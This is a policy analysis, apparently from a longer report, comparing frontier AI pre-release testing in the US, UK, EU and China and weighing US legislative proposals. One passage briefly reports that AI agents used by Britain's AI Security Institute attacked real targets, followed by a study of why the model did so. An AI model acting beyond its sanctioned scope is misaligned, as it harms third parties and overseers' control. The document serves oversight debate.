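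The order doesn't require officials or developers to announce that a model is covered or that a review has ended, so the lack of an announcement is not evidence that a developer declined to take part. It also means that outsiders can't yet judge whether the reviews find problems that the companies had missed. Even a yearly count of models reviewed and problems fixed would help, and it would reveal nothing useful to an attacker.

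### The clearinghouse

On 14 July the White House announced the order's other main project, the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, under the name GOLD EAGLE. As with the framework, the government did not name the companies taking part or publish their terms.

GOLD EAGLE depends on a law that may lapse. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits and disclosures when they share information about threats. Without that protection, a company might hesitate to report a flaw in its own product. When the White House launched the clearinghouse, the protections were due to expire on 30 September. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, quoted a senior administration official as saying that without renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged", according to Protect Democracy.

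In August the Senate passed a stopgap funding bill that would extend the protections only until 11 December. The House had included a ten-year extension in its annual defence bill, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, said he would block any renewal without unrelated changes. The Act doesn't mention AI, so Congress has not yet decided how far it protects information that AI systems find and share. Reporters have also raised questions about the Treasury's oversight of GOLD EAGLE and about who will pay for its central computer system.

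These difficulties also limit what pre-release review can achieve, because finding a software flaw early does little good until somebody repairs it.

### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Trump met the heads of the largest American AI companies at the White House on 29 September, the day after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. He asked them for "tremendous self-policing" as part of a voluntary safety pact, the White House Accord. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Associated Press, carried by ABC News, 2026) reports that in early November the administration had still not said how it would monitor the companies' compliance with the pact.

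The Accord resembles the commitments that companies made to Biden in 2023, which also relied on developers to keep their own promises. A public promise can still be useful, because customers, journalists and employees can hold a company to it, and breaking it gives Congress a reason to legislate. But it is hard to tell whether a company is keeping its promise if nobody outside the company is responsible for checking. The administration has partly addressed this problem by giving frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, as Hashim and colleagues reported.

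At about the same time, Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. Researchers normally use superintelligence to mean AI far more capable than people, but the administration uses it for the whole field, including ordinary software. By 30 September NIST had retitled its main web page on AI "Super intelligence". CAISI became CAISSI, with "Super Intelligence" in its full name, but this doesn't mean that the centre now studies only superhuman systems.

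On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The Force coordinates federal AI policy and the government's dealings with industry and public groups. Coordination had been a problem because Commerce, the Treasury, the security agencies and several White House offices all claimed a part in testing. A single coordinator could decide who tests which models for which dangers. Clayton comes from financial regulation, which requires companies to disclose their risks and have outside auditors check their accounts. It is too early to tell whether he will bring those methods to AI.

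### The testing centre's money and independence

CAISSI entered the autumn without a permanent director, and it has also lost staff. The Associated Press reports that it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. If a technical employee costs $300,000 a year including overheads, a modest assumption in this field, that would pay for about 33 people and leave nothing for computing. OpenAI, one of the companies CAISSI tests, has urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

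The centre's leadership has been unstable since before the order. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST, the parent agency, has since been acting director while still running NIST. An acting director with another full-time job has less time to recruit specialists or defend the centre in disputes with larger agencies.

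Two former government officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's leaders to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect current staff from reprisals. The evidence for this arrangement is weaker than for the vacancy and the budget because it comes only from these two unnamed sources. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI, but issued a statement pointing to the Super Intelligence Force and to a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from his council of science advisers.

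Critics fear that White House officials could tone down or hide findings that embarrass the AI industry, or let politics shape decisions about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would be in charge of such work. The risk is greatest when a result would harm a company the president favours or help one he is fighting.

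Others see an advantage for the centre in being close to the president. Trump's order gave it no role, and its budget suggests that it had few advocates in government. Direct access to the White House could bring it more influence and perhaps more money, and might help its specialists take part in reviews that the order assigned to other agencies.

The defence would be more convincing if the centre were still publishing. Being formally part of the Commerce Department did not protect it in June, when White House officials reportedly told it to stop publishing, so moving it closer to them may change less than critics fear. But while its reports are paused, outsiders cannot tell whether someone has altered a finding. The American car safety regulator, by contrast, publishes its crash-test results, so buyers can see when a popular car does badly. If CAISSI resumed publication and criticised a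 leading American model, that would be good evidence of its independence, whichever office its director reports to.

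## How do Britain, the European Union and China examine models before release?

Britain has a large, well-funded testing team, but no law requires developers to show it a model. The European Union has a law, but it leaves most of the testing to the developers. China requires many public AI services to pass an assessment before launch, although the assessment mostly covers the content of their answers.

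### Britain: expert testers without legal powers

In November 2023, Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, hosted an international AI summit at Bletchley Park and set up what is now the AI Security Institute. At the summit, governments and leading developers agreed to work together on testing models before release. "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework," Sunak said in an interview for The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

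Britain's AI Security Institute had just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024, according to its *Fourth progress report*. By 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff, a budget of £66 million a year and priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit the institute with bringing skilled people into government on lower salaries than companies pay. They also report that its pre-release tests have identified dozens of vulnerabilities.

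The AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after JD Vance's speech in Paris and almost four months before the US government renamed its own centre. A ministerial statement published by UK Parliament said the institute focuses on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, rather than on freedom of speech or deciding what counts as bias. The institute still lists alignment, human control and self-replication among its research areas.

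No law specifies what the AI Security Institute must publish, but it publishes a good deal. In 2026 it issued separate findings on Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra. The Mythos findings came out six days after Anthropic announced the model, and The Star reports that security experts cited them widely. The institute also gives away much of its testing software, including Inspect, which other national institutes use. After the institute's AI agents attacked real targets in July, it published an incident report and then a study of why one of the models, Mythos 5, had behaved that way. Outsiders can therefore judge much of the institute's work, but only the parts it chooses to publish.

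The UK AI Security Institute's weak point is its access to models. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States that could test Mythos Preview, but five months later it could not get the newer Mythos 5.1 before release. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American officials had tested them. A senior official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems first, and gave as a reason that the developers were "American companies". Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to a group of American organisations, and said it was working with the US government to widen access.

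The US government reversed its position 17 days after the request became public. American developers could again share models with the institute before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cites the Telegraph. The next day, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, after work with developers and the US government.

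Britain's institute has always needed the developer's consent, and the episode showed that in practice it has also needed the developer's own government not to object. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can't take privileged access for granted and should put more effort into other work, such as setting requirements for private testing firms.

Legislation could give the institute a right of access, but Parliament has not passed any. The Tony Blair Institute's undated paper *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* describes a frontier AI bill that the government was then drafting. In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* found that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI. The ten gaps it listed include the lack of legal powers to obtain models and to restrict or halt their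 deployment. It also noted that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

Another difficulty the committee noted is that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models outside Britain's legal reach. Britain could require testing before a developer sells a model to British customers, but the developer might respond by launching there late or not at all.

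Ministers have started with a narrower law. On 19 October they tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to help the government learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Secondary legislation and a consultation with industry will settle the details. In an opinion article, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) interprets the clause much more broadly, as giving ministers wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Both descriptions could be accurate, because ministers can use a broad power for a narrow purpose. Whether the institute gains a right to test unreleased models will depend more on the secondary legislation than on the clause.

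On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risk. He suggested that these experts might work inside the companies, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). Burnham offered this as a principle for international talks during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and did not announce a law requiring it. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office also promised another £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, but did not give the institute's share.

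### The European Union: developers test and officials can inspect

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's 2023 order. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can add a model trained with fewer operations because of its abilities or its number of users.

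Biden's order would not have required a company to report plans to train a model with 3 × 10^25 operations. Under the AI Act, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the Act's threshold, which may be before training ends. European officials can therefore learn of a model long before the public does. Trump's order gives American officials no right to that information.

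The developer must then evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming). It must also reduce any systemic risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties also apply to open-weight models that pose systemic risk, whereas the American framework reportedly excludes open-weight models.

A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to run the tests in more detail than the Act does. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the signatories, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Meta declined to sign when the code came out.

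Before placing a model on the market, a signatory has to decide what level of risk it would consider unacceptable and then test the model against that standard. The code names four risks that every signatory must examine:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- loss of human control
- harmful manipulation of people

The signatory must also bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one the company has already assessed, or the company has searched properly and found nobody suitable. The evaluators can be private firms. The company then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and sends the Commission's AI Office a report explaining its decision.

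This report is due by the time the model goes on sale. The AI Office can accept the full report up to 15 working days late if the developer is acting in good faith and sends an interim version, so customers may start using the model before officials have the complete evidence. The code requires the company to assess its model before release, but it doesn't set aside time for officials to check the assessment.

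Officials can check a model themselves under separate powers, which took effect on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can demand information, obtain access to a model for evaluation and order the developer to reduce a risk. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. According to Lawfare, it can commission independent evaluations that include access to source code. The Act allows officials to evaluate a model when the developer's information is insufficient or when they need to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists.

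The Commission can fine a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*, the powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based, and the Commission can fine a company just for refusing to supply information.

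The AI Office has more legal power over models than Britain's institute or its American counterpart, but that doesn't mean it tests them more often or better. The European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" with developers its first tool of choice and expects to use its formal powers where those talks are not enough. The dialogues began in 2025, during a one-year period when developers had duties that the Commission could not yet enforce.

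In November 2025, the Commission proposed amending the Act in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Its main proposed delay was to rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment and credit scoring. It did not change the start date for enforcement powers over developers of general-purpose models, which took effect on schedule. An older concession gives developers until August 2027 to bring models that were on the European market before August 2025 into line with the Act.

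### China: an assessment before a public launch

China's main rule is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023. The first draft would have required a security assessment of every generative AI service before launch. After objections from companies including Baidu and Xiaomi, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, limited the requirement to public services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, according to Tech Jack Solutions, a consultancy. Officials can still apply the requirement to almost any popular chatbot.

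A company that offers the public its own model, or one it has retrained, must file the service with the regulator. Connecting a product to a model already on file requires a simpler registration. For example, a travel agency that added a chatbot based on a filed model to its app would normally only have to register.

The developer does much of the testing itself or hires someone to do it. TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, lists 31 risks to look for in its technical standard *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. They include discrimination, copyright infringement, leaks of personal information, and unacceptable answers about China's political system and history. A national standard with similar requirements took effect in November 2025.

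The developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that covers all of these risks. It tests the model on a random sample of at least 1,000, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. It also keeps two smaller sets of at least 500 questions each. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions sampled from one set and no more than 5 percent of those sampled from the other. The second limit stops a developer from passing with a model that refuses every question that touches on politics.

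The developer sends its results, test questions and list of blocked keywords to the provincial office of the internet regulator. Provincial officials review the application first, then national officials. Tech Jack Solutions estimates that the process takes three to six months, compared with the 30 days in Trump's order. The regulator can take down services that skip this process, particularly those with many users or illegal content, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026).

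The regulator publishes lists of the services that complete the process. By 30 June 2026 it had announced 988 filings and 598 registrations, according to AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* reports 48 new filings in January and February, and the same organization gives 72 for March and April. That is about 30 a month, whereas CAISI had completed just over 40 evaluations in total by May 2026. China's regulator can handle this many because it checks consumer products against a standard list, and most of those products are far less advanced than frontier models.

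The list has no separate entry for hacking ability or for help with biological weapons. Some dangerous answers would count as threats to national security and could cause a model to fail. But the test covers what a service tells an ordinary user, and does not require anyone to remove the model's safeguards, give it hacking tools and measure how far it gets into a practice network. A model could therefore pass the Chinese assessment and still be as dangerous in the hands of a skilled attacker as the models that alarmed US officials in April 2026.

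Chinese officials have begun to pay more attention to such dangers. In September 2025 TC260 published a new version of its AI safety framework that added loss of control to its list of risks, according to China Briefing's *China's Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification*. The framework also discusses the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and weapons, but it is guidance and does not require companies to test for these dangers before launch. Chinese regulators usually add narrow rules for one technology at a time, which The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* calls "small-incision" legislation. They could add a compulsory frontier test in the same way.

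Such a test would also have to deal with open-weight models. The Interim Measures regulate services offered to the public inside China, and publishing a model's weights for anyone to download is arguably not such a service. Developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot also run public chatbots, which they need to file with regulators, but a filter on the Chinese chatbot does not affect the copies of the model that people download.

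### The international network

A network of public testing bodies set up in November 2024 has ten members, including Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan and Kenya, but not China. It began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. Members ran joint exercises in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. Singapore, Japan and Britain led one on whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The July 2025 exercise tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity risks, and the EU's AI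 Office helped run the cyber part, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The AI Security Institute lists nine participants in that exercise, and the United States is not among them. But CAISI hosted the network's San Diego meeting in December 2025, and said afterwards that it would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. The network develops common testing methods but has no right to see unreleased models, so its members would still need permission from Washington and Anthropic to test Mythos 5.1.

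### The four systems compared

| | Britain | European Union | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | AI Security Institute | The developer and outside evaluators; the AI Office can also test | The developer or a firm it hires; provincial and national regulators review | The Commerce Department's testing centre; security agencies for covered models |
| When | Before and after release, by agreement | Before release and throughout the model's life | Before a public service launches | Before and after release, by agreement; up to 30 days before trusted partners get a covered model |
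| Legal force | Voluntary | Compulsory, with fines and power to withdraw a model | Compulsory, with removal of unfiled services | Voluntary, though officials have used export controls separately |
| Main risks | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, weak safeguards, loss of control | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation | Political and illegal content, discrimination, privacy, commercial and personal rights | Cyberattacks under the order; also biological and chemical weapons at the Commerce Department's centre |
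| What the public sees | Many methods and selected results | The law, the code and some summaries by developers | The standard and lists of filed services | Some evaluations, with few since June 2026; the review framework is unpublished |

Carvao argued in May 2026 that Washington's push to test models before release "closely resembles" a tool China already had, though he added that the two countries were not adopting the same regime. The similarity he saw was that both governments wanted to examine powerful models early, since acting after release might be too late. The same is true of Britain, which began testing models before release under Sunak, and of the Biden administration, so this aim is not specific to China.

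The comparison looks stronger after the events of the summer, because developers in both countries now have to consider whether the government will tolerate a launch. In July *CNBC* reported that the administration was deciding which companies could use the newest models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. The report, republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), relied on two unnamed people, and a White House official denied that the government approves releases. Before the report, officials had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and asked OpenAI to limit a third.

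The methods are still very different. A Chinese company that wants to launch a chatbot must file it, and the standard sets the score it needs. An American company can legally decline the review, but it can't read the criteria in advance, and officials might use some other power against it. The American arrangement is therefore less compulsory than the Chinese one, but also less predictable for companies. Washington has also been involved in picking a developer's first customers, which isn't normally part of China's filing system.

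The two countries differ even more in what they test for. American reviewers test whether a model can break into computers, while Chinese reviewers test whether it will give a forbidden answer. The closest American equivalent to China's political tests is Trump's July 2025 instruction that agencies buy only language models that meet his standard of ideological neutrality, which does not restrict what the public may use. If a future administration made political neutrality a condition of release, the comparison with China would be much stronger.

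## Should testing be compulsory, and who should carry it out?

How much legal force testing should have and who should do it are separate choices, as the contrast between Britain and the European Union shows. American lawmakers are debating both.

### Voluntary agreements

President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson oppose new legal duties for developers. Johnson said in September 2026 that AI companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Trump had written the day before that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

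A better argument for voluntary testing is that it encourages cooperation. Testers learn most when a company's engineers give them a version with reduced safeguards and help them fix tools that don't work. A company that expects a penalty may send its lawyers instead and hand over only what the law requires. Officials can also start voluntary testing without waiting for Congress and change the terms quickly when models change.

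Under a voluntary scheme, a careless developer can refuse testing, and it may be the one that most needs it. Voluntary schemes don't protect companies from compulsion either. If officials fear a model, they will use whatever other law they have, as they did in June when they applied export controls to two of Anthropic's models.

### A duty to submit models

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, have proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which comes close to a simple duty to submit models for testing. The Energy Department would test models above a computing-power threshold, and developers that released a model without taking part in the testing would face steep daily fines, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Hawley told Roll Call that the administration was already doing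 some of this informally and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it".

Only Congress could put a duty to submit models for testing on a secure legal footing. Biden used the Defense Production Act to require reports from developers, but not access to their models.

The cost of compulsory testing depends on how many models it covers. Suppose five developers each release four major models a year and each review takes 30 days. Officials would have one or two reviews under way at any time. CAISI's budget could pay for roughly 33 people, who might manage that if someone else paid for the computing. If testing also covered monthly updates, officials would have about five reviews under way, with six or seven people on each.

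The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that a definition of "frontier" could be so broad that it burdens relatively harmless models or so narrow that it misses dangerous ones. A computing threshold, like the one in Biden's order, can have both faults.

If the law only required companies to submit their models for testing, a company could still release a model after officials had found a serious flaw. It would be harder for the company to claim in court that it had not known about the flaw, which is a deterrent for a company with a lot to lose but a weak one for a company close to bankruptcy.

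### Licensing

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further and require licences. The idea once had support in the industry. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability.

The case for licensing is strongest for open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw them after release and a later fine does not help the people they harm.

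A licensing system would have to define what a developer must prove, but officials have no agreed standard for safeguards, so decisions would depend heavily on their discretion. Officials would be blamed for a disaster they had permitted but would receive little blame for delaying useful products, so they would lean towards refusing. An administration could also hold up a company it disliked. Large developers could pay for lawyers and withstand delays more easily than small ones, so licensing might shield them from competition even though it was meant to restrain them.

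Licensing would need an act of Congress, and requiring a licence to publish open weights would probably prompt a First Amendment challenge. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that the Constitution protects computer source code as speech. Courts haven't settled whether that protection extends to model weights.

An emergency power to stop a release avoids some of these problems, because officials must justify stopping a particular model but don't have to approve the others. Several bills in Congress take this approach.

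### The proposals in Congress

The push for federal testing grew in September 2026, after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned that their companies' products might threaten humanity's existence. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their bill, arguing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough".

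The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to the Senate on 16 September with allies ranging from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies. They asked for binding safety standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits, and more examination of models before companies deploy them internally.

Another Senate measure would have the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, enforce disclosure duties on certain AI companies, according to *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026). Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles in October that included a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

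None of this led to a law before the November elections. Johnson signalled that the House would not act before its six-week recess, and most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate.

| Proposal | Main requirement | Power over release | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department tests of models above a computing threshold | Developers that don't take part may not release | Introduced |
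| Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act (H.R. 6356) | Evaluation of certain models before deployment | No general licence | Introduced |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Transparency, incident reports and independent verification | Replaced by the FRONTIER Act | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Published safety plans, yearly audits and licensed verifiers for the largest developers | Emergency orders | In House committees |
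| AI Kill Switch Act | Ability to slow, suspend or shut down a model | Emergency orders from Homeland Security | Introduced |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | End to work on superintelligent AI and its listed precursors | Outright ban | Introduced |

The Congressional Research Service cites H.R. 6356 as an example of compulsory testing before deployment, but the bill mainly addresses discrimination by algorithms in decisions such as hiring and housing. A model could pass the bill's tests and still be very good at breaking into computers.

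Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September, which would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the ban would reach existing systems. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. Testing would still matter under either ban, since officials would need a way to tell whether a system had the forbidden abilities.

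The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then lapses. Members are already discussing what the next Congress should do, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

### How the FRONTIER Act would work

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in June and introduced its successor, the FRONTIER Act, in July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors.

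The bill applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's order, and its duties grow with the size of the developer. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model before or when deploying it. Developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and had revenues above $50 million would also have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and pay for a yearly independent audit. The largest developers, with at least $10 billion in spending and revenues above $5 billion, would have to hire a private verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

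A verifier that concluded a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use, at first for up to 45 days. The Secretary would have to state the reasons for the order and the conditions for lifting it, and justify the order at a hearing if the developer asked for one. Anthropic had few such protections when officials restricted its models in June. The bill would make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but officials might still use export controls by giving a different reason.

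Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that developers would still make the first decision about releasing a dangerous model, based on their own assessment of costs and benefits. This objection is serious because U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines acceptable risk by whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. A 1 percent chance of a $1 billion loss has an expected cost of $10 million. A popular model could easily produce more benefit than that, yet few regulators would knowingly accept a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe.

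The bill's threshold is also flawed, because the Commerce Department could raise the 10^26 figure by regulation but not lower it. If training becomes more efficient, dangerous models could fall below the threshold, and officials would have to ask Congress to lower it.

Supporters can answer that the bill is still much stronger than current federal law. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, called it "the strongest ai safety proposal to date" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, but also asked for further changes. The Foundation for American Innovation also calls the emergency power unique.

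### State laws and federal preemption

California and New York have imposed duties on frontier developers, though neither state tests models itself. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. All frontier developers must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about any critical safety incident within 15 days. If an incident puts lives in immediate danger, they must alert the authorities within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027 and allows 72 hours for reporting incidents.

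The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding new duties of this kind. Overriding state law in this way is called preemption, and it has been the most disputed part of both proposals from Obernolte and Trahan. The June draft would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Industry, civil society and labour groups opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The new bill covers fewer subjects and leaves states free to protect children, regulate how businesses use AI and set rules for their own purchases, but its preemption has no end date.

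Developers have a good practical argument for a single standard. They train one model for the whole country, so a state that demanded a different test could delay the release everywhere. According to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), OpenAI has proposed what it calls "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. If Congress did this faithfully, developers would have one set of rules and the public would keep its existing protections.

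States have good reason to distrust the bargain, because they passed frontier AI laws while Congress passed none. Under preemption, they could no longer fill the gap if the federal rules proved weak or fell out of date. Cantwell opposes preemption if the federal standard is too weak. The administration has also challenged state AI laws in court. The Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

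The FRONTIER Act would give up less than the June draft's critics feared. Its yearly audits go beyond California's law. Its spending test would also cover a company that had spent $2 billion on AI but earned only $100 million a year, too little revenue for California to require a safety framework. The permanent preemption is harder to defend, because an end date would force Congress to revisit the rules, and the sponsors accepted one in June.

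### Which body should test

CAISSI, a civilian standards body, already has agreements with the main developers and can test for biological and chemical dangers as well as hacking. Trahan wants Commerce to handle AI safety instead of the security agencies, so that the work stays "out in the open". CAISSI has a small budget, which Congress could increase. A more serious problem is that its parent agency, NIST, works well with companies partly because it doesn't punish them. Companies might become more guarded if CAISSI also enforced a testing law. Congress could let CAISSI run the tests and give enforcement to another office.

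The NSA knows more about breaking into computers than any civilian body, and it can compare a model's methods with those of foreign spies. But it has a conflict of interest, because it helps defend American networks while using software flaws to spy on foreign ones. When a model finds an unknown flaw, the agency may want to keep it secret. The 2017 WannaCry attack disrupted British hospitals using a stolen NSA tool, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft software that the agency had kept secret.

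The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centres as assessors, and suggests those run by MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT and Carnegie Mellon University. Officials with security clearances would still make the final decision, as they do when outside assessors examine cloud services for the government. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

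The federation concedes that another assessor would take more time and money, but considers both manageable because the centres already have Defense Department contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. This is plausible for the money, but a 30-day review leaves little time for an extra step. The centres could avoid most of the delay by checking the benchmark and threshold in advance, then examining only a sample of the decisions on individual models.

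These centres would also be more independent of developers than of the government. The NSA sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses' communications and computing centre, so that centre would be an awkward choice to check the agency's work. A centre with a different sponsor would have less to lose by reporting the NSA's mistakes.

Hawley and Blumenthal would have the Energy Department do the testing. Its national laboratories design nuclear weapons and have powerful computers, so they could combine classified knowledge with civilian leadership. However, they have less experience than CAISI in negotiating with AI companies.

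Private evaluators can hire quickly and pay more than the government. But an evaluator chosen and paid by a developer has a reason to please that developer. Credit rating agencies had the same problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the mortgage securities that later collapsed. The FRONTIER Act is meant to correct this. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it could show that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate repair. This would give verifiers a commercial reason to report bad news, but also a reason to fill their reports with warnings.

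Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that government should do the testing at first, because no independent private market for it exists yet. Officials could hand some of the work to approved firms as the market grew. This order makes sense because a government that has never tested a model would struggle to judge which private firms test well.

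### Evaluators inside the companies

Some private evaluators now get far more access than a government team usually does. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

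OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and can publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. These terms look like an improvement on those for METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol earlier in the year, when OpenAI had a legal right to block some of METR's conclusions.

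METR's first results show why access matters. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the increase to AI's help with the research. METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Officials who relied on that report would have underestimated the acceleration too, and testing one finished model would not have corrected the error.

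Five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this conclusion on its expectations and overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The timing suggests that outside scrutiny may have influenced the company, but doesn't prove it.

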